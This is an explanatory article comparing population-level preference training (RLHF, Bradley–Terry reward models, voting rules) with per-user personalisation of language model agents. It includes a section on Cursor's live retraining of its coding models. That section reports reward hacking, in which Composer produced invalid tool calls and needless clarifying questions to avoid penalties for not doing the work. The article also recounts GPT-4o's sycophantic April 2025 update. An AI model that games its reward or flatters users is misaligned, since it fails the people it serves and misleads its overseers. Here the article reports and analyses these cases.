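# Personalising language model agents from one user's feedback, compared with preference training on pooled data

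## Two ways for a language model to learn what people want

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in response to text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on these models, as do assistants that write code, search the web or manage a calendar. A model trained only on a large amount of writing has no particular tendency to be useful to the person typing, so developers fit it to human preferences in one of two broad ways. Population-level preference training uses judgements pooled from many people to train one model that everyone shares. Personalisation adapts the behaviour of such a model to a single user, based on what that user says and does while working with it.

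Suppose Mara and Tom give the same assistant the same forty-page report and ask for a summary. Each gets a page. Mara has a meeting in five minutes, wanted three lines, and complains that the page is too long. Tom complains that it is too short, because he has to check the findings and wanted the figures and caveats. Neither is wrong about the summary's quality. Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, gives a similar example of users who want a concise definition and users who want a detailed explanation, and treats the difference as a legitimate one about what helps a given person. The effect of the two complaints depends on how the developer has set the assistant up to learn from feedback and on which parts of the system can change.

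### The model, the prompt and the agent

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next, given the text so far. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model is a neural network, made of layers of simple units that pass numbers forward to one another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) explains that a weight is the strength of one connection between units, and that training adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. GPT-3, the 2020 OpenAI model that much of the early work in this field builds on, has 175 billion weights. The weights normally stay fixed after training, however many people use the model.

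The prompt is the text that the model receives before it begins to write. It contains the user's request and usually much more, such as the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and anything else the surrounding software inserts. Text in the prompt can change the output considerably without changing any of the model's weights, which researchers call in-context learning. If Mara types "in three lines", she will probably get three lines, but she has to type it every time.

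An agent is a language model together with software that lets it act. *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a loop in which the agent takes in an observation, may retrieve something from memory, computes an action, receives feedback, and may then update the memory. The action can be a sentence, a search, a call to another program or an edit to a file. An agent given Mara's request might find the report on a shared drive, decide whether to ask her how long the summary should be, and email the result to her colleagues. She may well have views on all three steps, and only some of those views concern the writing.

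### The pooled route

Population-level preference training usually means reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that later work followed, which OpenAI used to train its InstructGPT models. The training started from GPT-3, which had already learnt to predict text from large collections of writing (pretraining), and had three stages.

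In the first stage, a team of 40 contractors wrote example answers to about 13,000 prompts, and OpenAI trained GPT-3 to produce similar answers. In the second stage, the contractors ranked alternative outputs for about 33,000 prompts, and OpenAI used the rankings to train a reward model, a separate network that predicts, as a single number, how much people would like a given response to a prompt. In the third stage, the language model answered a further 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored the answers in place of the contractors, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more probable. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model and repeat the second and third stages.

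The pipeline has since become one part of a longer process. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) places it between training on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics. Direct preference optimisation, a popular and simpler alternative, omits the separate reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse responses.

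A ranking tells a developer which response someone preferred and gives no number, while the third stage needs a number. The Bradley–Terry model supplies the link. It assumes that every response has a hidden score r, and that people's choices reflect the scores with some noise:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If two summaries have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of winning the comparison. If one leads by one point, its chance is about 73 per cent, and if it leads by two points, about 88 per cent. Lambert notes that adding the same constant to every score changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 7 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

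To fit the reward model, the training program computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), for each pair of responses that a person has judged. The penalty is about 0.31 when the chosen response scores one point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores one point lower. The program adjusts the reward model's weights to reduce the total penalty, and the pairs that the model ranks wrongly influence the adjustment most. The formula has no term for the person judging, so, as Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback*, one set of scores has to represent both Mara's and Tom's preferences.

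The third stage mostly uses policy gradient algorithms, where "policy" means the model being trained. These algorithms calculate which small change to each weight would have made the model's latest output more probable. They then move the weights in that direction if the output scored better than average, and in the opposite direction if it scored worse. Because the reward model only approximates what people like, developers also subtract a penalty from the score. The penalty grows as the model diverges from its state before this stage, which limits how much training can change the model to raise its score.

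On the pooled route, Mara's complaint, if the developer uses it at all, becomes one data point in a collection of other people's judgements. It has no effect until someone has refitted the reward model, retrained the language model and released the result. Tom's complaint goes into the same collection and pushes the model in the opposite direction. Mara and Tom both get the same retrained model, and so do users who never complained.

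### The individual route

A personalised assistant responds to Mara's complaint by changing something that affects only her summaries. In the simplest design, the software stores an instruction under her account, such as "keep summaries to three lines", and adds it to the prompt the next time she asks for a summary. Tom's account gets a different instruction.

User state is whatever a system stores and updates about one user. It may consist of notes, a list of numbers, a probability distribution or a set of weights. The base model is the language model before it is adapted to a particular user, usually after RLHF. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the same term for the network straight after pretraining. Personalisation therefore builds on pooled training. Mara's note, for example, works only because training on thousands of strangers' judgements has already produced a model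 that follows instructions.

An agent that learns from one user can use more kinds of feedback than rankings. Gârbacea separates explicit feedback, such as ratings, corrections and stated preferences, from implicit feedback, such as a user's edits or the course of a conversation. If Mara deletes two thirds of the summary without comment, her edit is implicit feedback that the system has to interpret.

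Interpreting the user's feedback is the weak point of the whole approach. InstructGPT's reward model was trained on rankings for tens of thousands of prompts, whereas Mara's note is based on one remark made in a hurry. "Too long" could apply to every summary, to summaries before meetings, or to that one page. Her preferences may also change, which is called preference drift. A user may gain expertise or have more time to read, and a note that was right in March can then be wrong in June. A system that can only add to its notes will handle this badly.

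### Speed, granularity and update rules

People who call one method faster than another may mean that the system needs fewer pieces of feedback before its behaviour fits the user, or that its behaviour changes sooner after each piece of feedback. A method can be fast in one sense and slow in the other. A large developer might gather ten thousand comparisons in a day but take weeks to train on them and release a new model. A personal assistant might adjust a number after every message but still need fifty messages before the number is useful. Mara's note does well in both senses, provided that it records the right thing.

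Granularity also has two parts: whose behaviour an update changes (everyone's, a group's or one user's), and how finely it assigns credit or blame within what the system did (to a whole response, a single decision or a single token). Training on example answers works token by token, since the example supplies the right next token at each position. RLHF, as Lambert describes it, works at the level of the response. Suppose Mara liked the summary apart from a closing paragraph of caveats. A low score for the whole response lowers the probability of every token in it, including the good opening, and it takes many comparisons to isolate the real fault. The problem is worse with an agent, because Mara may object to one decision, such as emailing the summary before she had read it, but have no objection to twenty others.

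An update rule is a procedure, such as a policy gradient, that turns one piece of feedback into a change in stored state or weights. For written notes, Hu and colleagues split this procedure into formation, which extracts information that may be useful later from an interaction, and evolution, which merges the new information with existing notes, removes duplicates and resolves conflicts. A separate retrieval step selects which notes go into the prompt, and a note that isn't retrieved has no effect on the model's response.

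When a preference is stored as a number, the update rule can be simple arithmetic. For example, a system might represent Mara's preference for length on a scale from 0 (short) to 1 (long), start at 0.5, and after each reaction move one fifth of the way towards what the reaction indicated. One "too long" would take the value to 0.4, and a second would take it to 0.32. With a step of four fifths, a single complaint would take it to 0.1. The system would then learn from less feedback, but one careless remark would also move the value much further from what Mara wants. Much of designing an update rule is choosing how far to trust a single reaction.

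### Four places to store a preference

The survey *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) groups personalisation methods by technique into prompting, retrieval and training on individual preferences. One can also group them by where the preference is stored, which has more effect on who can read, correct or delete it.

Mara's note is the simplest example of text kept outside the model. Anyone with access can read it, and she can correct it by editing a sentence. *From Volume to Value* (2026) describes a system of this kind that keeps a compact memory on the user's device and updates it from activity logs, without training any weights for that user. However, notes take up room in the prompt, and they depend on the system retrieving the right ones. Gârbacea adds that prompts can steer the surface features of a response but are less effective at changing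 the reasoning behind it.

A system can represent a user with a vector, a list of numbers stored outside the language model, and use it to choose among candidate responses, rank stored notes or pick an action. The vector takes little space and can be adjusted in small steps, but few people could tell by looking at it what it holds about the user. Li and colleagues give each known user a vector made of a part common to everyone plus a personal offset, and feed it into the network alongside the words of the request. They train the vectors and the language model together, so although the system stores each user's vector separately, the vector is useless without the model it was trained with.

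Text and numbers like these form an external layer of user state, kept outside the network. This layer affects the agent's behaviour through the prompt, retrieval, the choice of action or the scoring of outputs.

**An adapter.** This is a small set of extra weights attached to a model whose original weights stay fixed. The commonest kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA*. Much of a language model's work consists of multiplying a list of numbers x by a large table of weights W₀. LoRA leaves W₀ alone and adds a correction, the product of two thin tables B and A:

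h = W₀x + BAx

Here h is the layer's output, and training changes only B and A. B starts as all zeros, so the adapter changes nothing at first. If W₀ has 12,288 rows and 12,288 columns, as in GPT-3, it holds about 151 million weights. At rank 4, B has four columns and A has four rows, so together they hold 98,304 weights. This smaller size matters when every user needs a separate version of the model. By the paper's calculation, a hundred full copies of GPT-3 would take up about 35 terabytes, while one copy with a hundred adapters would take up about 354 gigabytes.

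Training can also write a preference directly into the model's own weights, W₀ and its counterparts throughout the network. The model then needs no extra parts when it runs. But changing a shared model affects every user, so limiting the change to Mara requires a full copy of the model for her. Hu and colleagues, whose survey calls this method internal parametric memory, judge that retraining for each new item is costly and tends to erase old ones. They therefore consider the method better suited to specialist knowledge than to small pieces of information about a person.

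Adapters are a borderline case, but training one counts as a weight update, though a developer can undo it. The survey classes adapters as external parametric memory because the original weights stay unchanged and deleting B and A restores the base model exactly. But an adapter changes the model's computation directly rather than giving it something to read. It does so for every token, at every layer where it is installed, even when the request has nothing to do with summaries. A developer can even add BA into W₀ before running the model, leaving no separate adapter, and subtract it later. Mara also can't open the adapter and correct a line. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* (2026), another survey of agent memory, describes memory in both adapters and weights as harder to inspect, edit, trace to the observation behind it, or move to a model with a different architecture.

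Any system that learns from people's reactions, pooled or individual, has to settle the same questions. Does feedback mean a ranking, a correction, an edit or the next message? What does the feedback change, and in which of the four places? What rule turns a reaction into a change, and how many reactions and how much time does it take before the user notices? Whose behaviour does the update alter, and does it act on a response, a decision or a token? Judging the evidence also requires knowing whether the feedback came from real people at work, people whose stored histories the researchers replayed, or simulated users (language models or programs that play a person with assigned preferences).

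## Preference training with one reward model for everyone

When a developer pools Mara's "too long" with Tom's "too short", what the reward model learns depends on an assumption built into ordinary RLHF. Li and colleagues call it preference uniformity. For a given prompt, every user has the same probability of preferring one response to another:

P(A preferred to B | prompt, user) = P(A preferred to B | prompt)

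If that were true, Mara and Tom would have the same taste and their disagreement would be noise, like the difference between two readings from one imprecise thermometer. Li and colleagues think the assumption may be reasonable for preferences most people share, such as those for factual accuracy or safety, but not for style, where people really differ.

### From votes to a score

Li and colleagues prove that a reward model that minimises the usual training loss predicts the same probability that any given person will prefer response A to response B for a given prompt. That probability is exactly the fraction of comparisons between A and B for that prompt in the training data that A won.

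The proof takes a few lines. Let p be the fraction that A won and s the gap between the two scores, r(A) − r(B). The average penalty over these comparisons is

−p log σ(s) − (1 − p) log σ(−s)

and its slope with respect to s is σ(s) − p. The penalty is lowest where the slope is zero, so σ(s) = p, which means s = ln(p / (1 − p)). Only the count of votes on each side enters the calculation. A population of people who all waver and a population split into two firm camps can therefore produce the same gap.

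The lemma holds for a reward model that can set the gap for every pair freely. A real network uses the same weights for all prompts, so it can only approximate this. The proof also treats each pair separately, which works when a prompt has two candidate responses. With three responses A, B and C, the gaps aren't independent, because the gap between A and C must equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C.

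Li and colleagues describe the result as equivalent to majority voting, which is slightly imprecise because the reward model still reflects the size of the majority. A 58 per cent preference produces a much smaller gap in scores than a 98 per cent one. Most of that difference disappears later, when the developer uses the scores to train the language model.

### A 60/40 split, worked through

Suppose that 60 per cent of users are like Mara and choose A, the three-line summary, in 90 per cent of comparisons. The other 40 per cent are like Tom and choose B, the full page, equally often. If everyone contributes the same number of comparisons, A wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58 of them. The reward gap is ln(0.58 / 0.42), or about 0.32.

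A reward model fitted to the first group alone would have a gap of about 2.20 in favour of A, and one fitted to the second group a gap of 2.20 in favour of B. The pooled model would suit people who hardly care which summary they get, but nobody in this population is like that. It is also less accurate for the minority, because it puts their chance of preferring A at 58 per cent when the true figure is 10. That is an error of 48 points, against 32 for the majority. Li and colleagues show that the smaller group always has the larger error, which grows with the size of the majority. With an 80/20 split it would be 64 points.

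The developer now trains the language model against these scores. Write π for the probabilities that the trained model gives to its responses and π_ref for the probabilities it started with. The penalty for moving away from the starting point is β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of π from π_ref. For a single prompt, the expected score minus this penalty is the sum over responses y of

π(y) · [r(y) − β ln(π(y) / π_ref(y))]

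At the best π, no shift of probability from one response to another can raise the total, so the expression in square brackets must have the same value for every response. Solving for π gives the KL-regularised optimum:

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

Direct preference optimisation uses the same formula, rearranged to express the score in terms of the policy, so the lemma covers it too.

With an even starting policy and β = 0.1, the odds in favour of A are exp(0.32 / 0.1), or about 25 to 1. The model writes the three-line summary about 96 per cent of the time, for Tom as well as for Mara. That share would fall to about 66 per cent at β = 0.5 and to 58 per cent, matching the vote, at β = 1. Li and colleagues used 0.5 in one of their experiments and 0.1 in another, so 0.1 is a plausible setting.

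They also tested ordinary direct preference optimisation on a split much like this one. They took ten annotators' comparisons of Reddit post summaries and replaced the real preferences with simulated ones, so that seven annotators preferred the longer summary and three the shorter. The trained model ranked the two summaries correctly 75 per cent of the time for the majority and 25 per cent for the minority. Because the groups had opposite preferences, any ranking that was right for one was wrong for the other. A version with a separate vector for each annotator reached 89 and 94 per cent respectively, but for annotators not in its training data it scored 55 per cent, the same as the shared model.

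### More than two answers

With three or more candidate responses, a reward model has to fit conflicting votes into one consistent set of scores. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the ideal case of unlimited comparisons and freely adjustable scores, in which the reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, named after an eighteenth-century voting rule. A response's Borda score is its chance of beating another candidate drawn at random.

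Suppose 55 per cent of users like three lines best, then half a page, then a full page. The other 45 per cent like half a page best, then a full page, then three lines. Three lines gets 55 per cent of the vote against each alternative, so its Borda score, the average of the two, is 0.55. Half a page gets 45 per cent against three lines and 100 per cent against a full page, so its score is 0.725. The reward model therefore ranks half a page first, although most users prefer three lines. Halpern and colleagues note the classic criticism that the Borda rule can favour bland answers over distinctive ones that some people love and others dislike.

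The ranking also depends on which candidates the developer generated. If the pool held nine nearly identical three-line summaries instead of one, they would rank above the half-page summary even if no user changed their mind. Label processing affects the ranking too. Halpern and colleagues point out that many developers replace split votes with the majority's choice before fitting the reward model, which amounts to a different voting rule. In this example, that rule would rank the three-line summary first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists failure to follow majorities among the known faults of RLHF, but *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 proof that RLHF does follow them if a single evaluator labels each comparison.

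### The argument for learning individual preferences

Gârbacea concludes from losses like these that language models in general should learn personal preferences instead of aggregated ones. The premise is that people who judge responses differ in expertise, culture, values and circumstances, so their disagreement is information that training should keep. The lemma supports this only in part. It shows that pooling discards the record of who disagreed, but it gives no way to distinguish a careless annotator from a sincere dissenter when both cast the same vote.

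A second premise is that no way of combining preferences is neutral. Gârbacea cites Arrow's 1950 theorem that no rule for merging people's rankings can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions all at once. Gârbacea accepts that the theorem doesn't apply directly to RLHF, which works with probabilities and continuous scores, and treats it as motivation. The example of the three summaries illustrates the premise more simply, since two standard ways of processing identical opinions produce different winners.

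The average user may not exist, and the disadvantages of being in the minority can accumulate. Someone in the minority on formality, level of detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong on all three. If three independent preferences each divide people 60/40, a model that follows the majority on each fully suits only about 22 per cent of users. The other 78 per cent get at least one thing they didn't want, though only about 6 per cent are in the minority on all three. Real preferences are probably correlated, which would change these figures, but a model can still follow the majority on every question and fully suit few people.

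Gârbacea adds that developers collect judgements from a few thousand people at a single point in time, then deploy the model to billions whose needs keep changing. This is a fair criticism of the data, though more varied annotators and more frequent retraining would partly address it without personalisation.

A reward model trained on pooled data can distinguish unanimous agreement from an even split, because by the lemma an even split produces a gap of zero and near-unanimity a large one. The technical premise that it cannot is therefore wrong as stated, but Halpern and colleagues give a version that holds. With one comparison per person, a reward model cannot distinguish an indifferent population from one divided evenly into strongly opposed camps. This is a serious loss for personalisation, because only the divided population needs separate treatment. Under mild conditions, two comparisons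 per person are enough to recover the difference, if the developer records who made them.

The remaining premises are that personalisation is practical, and that it helps minorities without hurting anyone else. Gârbacea cites software that serves thousands of adapters at once from a single graphics processor, and gains of 15 to 30 per cent on LaMP, a benchmark built from people's stored writing. The second premise holds in the 60/40 example, because a model given each user's group would serve the minority far better and the majority slightly better. But the example assumes that this information is available, and obtaining it is the main difficulty.

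Gârbacea answers six objections, some more convincingly than others. One is that current models already satisfy hundreds of millions of people. Gârbacea replies that these users have never tried anything better, which may be right but would support almost any change to a product. Another objection is that preferences are too unstable to learn. Gârbacea replies that tastes in style and level of expertise are fairly stable, while urgency and the amount of detail people want vary with the situation, and that a system should model the two kinds differently. Gârbacea concedes a good deal here, since Mara's "too long" could belong to either kind. A third objection is that personalised models could manipulate people. Gârbacea replies that pooled models also influence people, by making them more alike. That is a reason to worry about both, but it doesn't show that the risks are equal.

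### The case for pooling

Individual judgements are noisy, and pooling averages the noise out. With 1,000 comparisons of the same two summaries, the standard error on the 58 per cent figure is about 1.6 percentage points, so the developer can be confident that A is ahead. With ten comparisons it is about 16 points, and the order could easily be wrong. Pooling matters most for faint preferences that many people share, such as a slight liking for clearer wording. A strong personal preference can be detected with fewer comparisons. If someone chooses A nine times out of ten, a single comparison will give the wrong order 10 per cent of the time, and the majority of three will be wrong less than 3 per cent of the time. But few users judge the same thing three times. They react to emails, code and travel plans, and a system has to work out what those reactions have in common.

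Other people's data can help even when the aim is to serve one person. Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, analyse a design in which everyone's judgements train a shared set of k features, and each user has only k weights that set how much each feature counts. If a language model represents each response as 4,096 numbers, separate linear reward models for 1,000 users have about 4.1 million weights to learn in total. With eight shared features, the total falls to about 41,000, and each new user adds only eight. PReF, a later system, builds on per-user weights of this kind.

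Park and colleagues prove a bound on how far the resulting policy can fall short for a given user. One part of the bound shrinks as the total number of comparisons from all users grows. Another part shrinks only as that user provides more comparisons, and a matching lower bound shows that no method can avoid a loss of this kind. Pooling therefore reduces the amount of data a system needs from Tom, but the system still needs some. The result also assumes that the existing users are varied enough to reveal all the features, and that a new user's taste is some mixture of theirs. People with very unusual tastes, who have the most to gain from personalisation, are the most likely to violate the second assumption.

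In the 60/40 example, if pooled data have already revealed the two groups and their sizes, a new user who chooses the full page once belongs to the minority with probability 0.36 / 0.42, or about 86 per cent. Without the pooled data, that single choice would be ambiguous.

Some standards should not vary between users. A false figure in the summary is false for both Mara and Tom, whether or not they like it, and a system that follows one person's approval can learn to flatter. Gârbacea agrees, and proposes "bounded personalization", which sorts behaviour by whom it affects. Tone, format, length and technical level can be personalised. Value-laden or sensitive topics need safeguards such as transparency and user control. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that could harm others stay the same for everyone. Gârbacea's position paper therefore argues for adding a personal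 layer to pooled training, and the dispute is over how much that layer should control.

### Changing the voting rule

A developer can also keep one model for everyone and combine the votes differently. Park and colleagues first estimate a reward for each person and then merge the N rewards with a formula that has one adjustable setting, α:

Agg(r₁, …, r_N) = (1/α) · ln[(1/N) · (exp(αr₁) + … + exp(αr_N))]

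At α = 0 the formula becomes the plain average. As α falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest of the individual rewards, so training concentrates on whoever is worst served. To use the formula, a developer must know who made each judgement, which ordinary pooled data may not include.

A rule that protects the worst-off also gives people a reason to exaggerate. In an example from Park and colleagues, people report how strongly they favour each of two answers. One person leans 60/40 towards the first answer and everyone else leans 80/20 towards the second. If everyone reports honestly, a worst-off rule puts the second answer ahead by two to one. But if the first person claims to favour the first answer by 87 to 13, the result moves to exactly 60/40, which is their true preference. Park and colleagues propose charging people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. That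 might work with paid annotators, but it is hard to imagine charging ordinary users who click a thumbs-down button.

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, compared using the average, minimum or maximum of the groups' rewards with an adaptive version of Park's formula that gives more weight to groups the model has served badly so far. They trained Gemma-2B, a small Google model, to predict answers to Pew opinion surveys and treated each country as a group. The adaptive rule gave the most even results across countries, with a fairness index of about 0.99 out of 1 on the best measures, and its overall accuracy was competitive. The rewards came from models trained on stored survey answers, so no live users took part. Treating countries equally also doesn't help people who disagree with others in their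 own country.

Nash learning from human feedback doesn't use a single score. It trains a policy whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any other policy. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure alignment methods by how far average user satisfaction can fall below the best achievable level. Some loss is unavoidable because comparisons don't record how strongly people feel. When each user gives one comparison, no method has a smaller worst-case loss than Nash learning. The worst case for RLHF is at least about twice as bad, and with the KL penalty it can be exponentially worse, though the proof relies on comparisons of responses very different from those the model usually writes. In practice the advantage looks smaller. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) cites a summarisation experiment in which a Nash-trained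 model beat an RLHF-trained one 59.8 per cent of the time, though Nash learning poses a harder optimisation problem.

Nash learning would not help Tom, however. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, show that with two answers and no KL penalty, Nash learning and RLHF both always give the answer with more support, however narrow the lead. Their alternative produces each answer roughly in proportion to its support. They tested it on Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with GPT-4.1 standing in for annotators who wanted opposite styles. For the worst-represented group, the ratio of an answer's frequency to its support was 0.50, against 0.38 for direct preference optimisation. The two methods won nearly the same share of comparisons against the original model (84.0 against 84.8 per cent). In a synthetic test with ten colours, where the probabilities could be measured exactly,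 proportionality reduced that share much more, from 86 to 62 per cent.

The table applies these rules to the 60/40 example. A "match" means that the user gets the summary they would have picked in a comparison. The worst-off row assumes that the starting policy produces each summary equally often. It also sets each person's average score for the two summaries to zero, because comparisons alone don't determine that average.

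| Rule | How often the model writes A | Match for the 60% | Match for the 40% | Average match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RLHF, β = 0.1 | 96% | 87% | 13% | 57% |
| Nash learning, no KL penalty | 100% | 90% | 10% | 58% |
| Proportional (Kim and colleagues) | 58% | 56% | 44% | 51% |
| Worst-off first (Park and colleagues) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| A separate policy for each group | 100% or 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

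The fairer rules help the minority but lower the average, because the majority loses more than the minority gains. No shared policy can average more than 58 per cent here, because it has to write A equally often for everyone and does best by always writing A. Under the proportional rule, Tom gets the full page he wants 42 per cent of the time, but Mara gets one just as often, and neither can predict when.

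## Retraining a shared model on live feedback: Cursor and GPT-4o

Pooled training can be fast. By March 2026 Cursor, which makes a code editor with a built-in AI agent, could retrain the agent's model on users' reactions and release a new version as often as every five hours. But all users get the same version. If one user wants code without explanation and another wants every change explained, faster retraining only means that both sooner get whatever compromise the pooled reactions produce.

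### Tab, the precursor

Cursor first used the method on Tab, a small model that predicts a programmer's next edit. Tab runs whenever the user types a character or moves the cursor, which adds up to over 400 million requests a day. If the model's confidence in a prediction is high enough, the editor shows the predicted edit, and the user accepts it by pressing the Tab key or ignores it.

A wrong suggestion is a distraction, so the system also has to decide when to show nothing. GitHub Copilot, a rival product, used a separate filter for this in 2022, which estimated a score from 11 features and dropped any suggestion below 15 per cent. Cursor trained the decision into Tab itself. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate the reward with a simplified version: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the user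 will accept with probability p, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

This is positive only when p is above 25 per cent, so training favours suggestions above that threshold and silence below it. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible jumps to other places in the code. Cursor sets the same threshold for everybody. A programmer who hates interruptions might prefer 50 per cent, which would need rewards of 0.5 and −0.5.

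The retrained Tab made 21 per cent fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. If the second figure is relative, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected fewer. For example, if the old model had made 100 suggestions and users had accepted 25, the new one would have made 79, users would still have accepted about 25, and rejections would have fallen from 75 to 54. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain don't say how many users the comparison covered or how long it ran.

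### Why the data has to be fresh

Tab learns by a policy gradient, the kind of algorithm that RLHF uses in its last stage. The calculation rests on a theorem about the slope of the average reward J as the model's weights change:

∇J = E[R(s, a) · ∇ log π(a | s)]

Here s is the situation, a is the model's action, R is the reward, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action. The average, E, must be taken over actions sampled from the current model. Data from the model being trained is called "on-policy". After a single update, the reactions Cursor has already collected are to an earlier model's actions, so they are slightly off-policy.

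A developer can correct for this by giving more weight to old examples that the new model would produce more often. But an output's weight is the product of the weights of its tokens. If the new model makes each token of a 1,000-token output just 1 per cent more probable, that output's weight is 1.01 to the power of 1,000, or about 21,000, and a few such examples would outweigh all the others.

Stale data can also push a model too far. Suppose users would like an agent to ask a few more questions before it starts work. Their reactions to the current version favour questions, so the first update makes questions more common. Training on the same reactions again would push the agent to ask even more, although the new version may already ask enough. Only reactions to the new version would show this. Cursor addressed the problem in Tab by updating quickly, taking 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version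 and collect the data for the next step.

### Composer's five-hour loop

Composer, the much larger model behind Cursor's agent, edits files, runs commands and searches the web. It gets most of its training in simulation. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (Cursor's research team, 2026) describes how the team started from Kimi K2.5, an open model with 1.04 trillion weights, trained it further on code, and then ran reinforcement learning on simulated coding sessions.

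In simulation, the model can attempt the same task many times, so the training program can compare good attempts with bad ones, whereas a real request yields one attempt. A failed live session also wastes a customer's time as well as computing time. Federico Cassano, the research lead for Composer 2, says in Sequoia Capital's interview *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that people won't use a bad model, so they won't supply the feedback to improve it. Live training can therefore only refine a model that is already good.

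Retraining on live feedback is attractive because it doesn't require a simulated user. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing it. Simulating the user introduces errors into training that real reactions avoid.

In each cycle, software in the editor first records how people respond to the current version of the model. Cursor collects billions of tokens of these interactions and converts the responses into rewards. The training program then adjusts all of the model's weights. Before release, Cursor tests the new version for significant regressions, using CursorBench, a collection of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions, among other tests. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new version to people who use Auto, the setting that lets Cursor choose the model, and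 the cycle begins again.

In simulated training, Cursor generates new attempts while the weights are still changing, which keeps the processors busy but makes some data slightly stale. To keep its data fresh, the live loop has to wait for users to react to the latest version. Cassano says that, as a result, processors stand idle for long periods and each update has to be very large.

### What Cursor measured

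Cursor ran an A/B test of the method on Composer 1.5, giving different users different versions and comparing the results. The share of the agent's edits that stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28 per cent, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 per cent, and latency, the delay before a response, fell by 10.3 per cent.

These results come from real people at work, which is rare in this field, but Jackson and colleagues give few details of the design. They don't report the number of users, the length of the test, the margins of error or the starting rates, and they don't explain how they identified dissatisfied messages. If the changes are relative, an edit survival rate of 80 per cent would have risen to about 82 per cent, and a 10 per cent rate of dissatisfied follow-ups would have fallen to about 9.7 per cent. The three measures may also be linked, because people who wait less may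 complain less even if the code is no better. An edit can also survive because nobody checked it.

The averages also don't show which users benefited. A version that wrote fewer code comments could please most users but annoy people like Tom, and the average would still rise.

### Broken tool calls and needless questions

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises a model's score without achieving what the score is meant to measure. Cursor found two cases in Composer's live training. In both, the model could avoid a bad score by not doing the work.

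The first involved tool calls, the structured commands with which an agent reads a file or runs a program. Cursor's pipeline originally discarded any example with an invalid call, and Composer began to produce invalid calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Suppose the reward is 1 for a successful attempt and −1 for a failed one, and Composer succeeds at a hard task 20 per cent of the time. An attempt with valid calls then receives −0.6 on average, so training makes such attempts less probable. Invalid calls are never penalised because they are discarded, so their share of the responses grows. Cursor fixed this by keeping the invalid calls in the data as negative examples.

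The second case was harder to spot. Part of the reward depended on the edits that Composer made, so that part couldn't penalise a clarifying question. Some questions are useful, since a vague request can lead an agent to change the wrong thing. But the reward never made further questions a bad choice, so training kept making them more common and the editing rate fell sharply. Cursor noticed the fall through monitoring and changed the reward function, though Jackson and colleagues don't say how. Tab's simplified reward has the same structure, since showing no suggestion scores zero and avoids any penalty. This works as intended for Tab because showing no suggestion does no harm, whereas an agent that avoids editing is failing at its job.

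Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking more likely but also easier to notice, because people who are trying to finish their work will object. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model. That condition is hard to meet. In the second case, Cursor found the problem by monitoring the editing rate, while the reward kept encouraging the behaviour. The argument is weaker still when users enjoy the fault.

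### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's standard model, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as the single-minded pursuit of human approval. The updated model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time.

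OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains such updates by reinforcement learning on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The relative weights of these signals shape the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's responses, and changed the use of memory and fresher data. In OpenAI's early assessment, each change had looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

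This example of how that can happen uses invented numbers, as OpenAI hasn't published its own. Suppose a flattering answer scores one point lower than a frank one on the main signal and two points higher on the thumbs signal. If thumbs make up 20 per cent of the total, the flattering answer scores 0.4 points lower overall (−0.8 + 0.4). At 40 per cent it scores 0.2 points higher (−0.6 + 0.8), although neither signal has changed.

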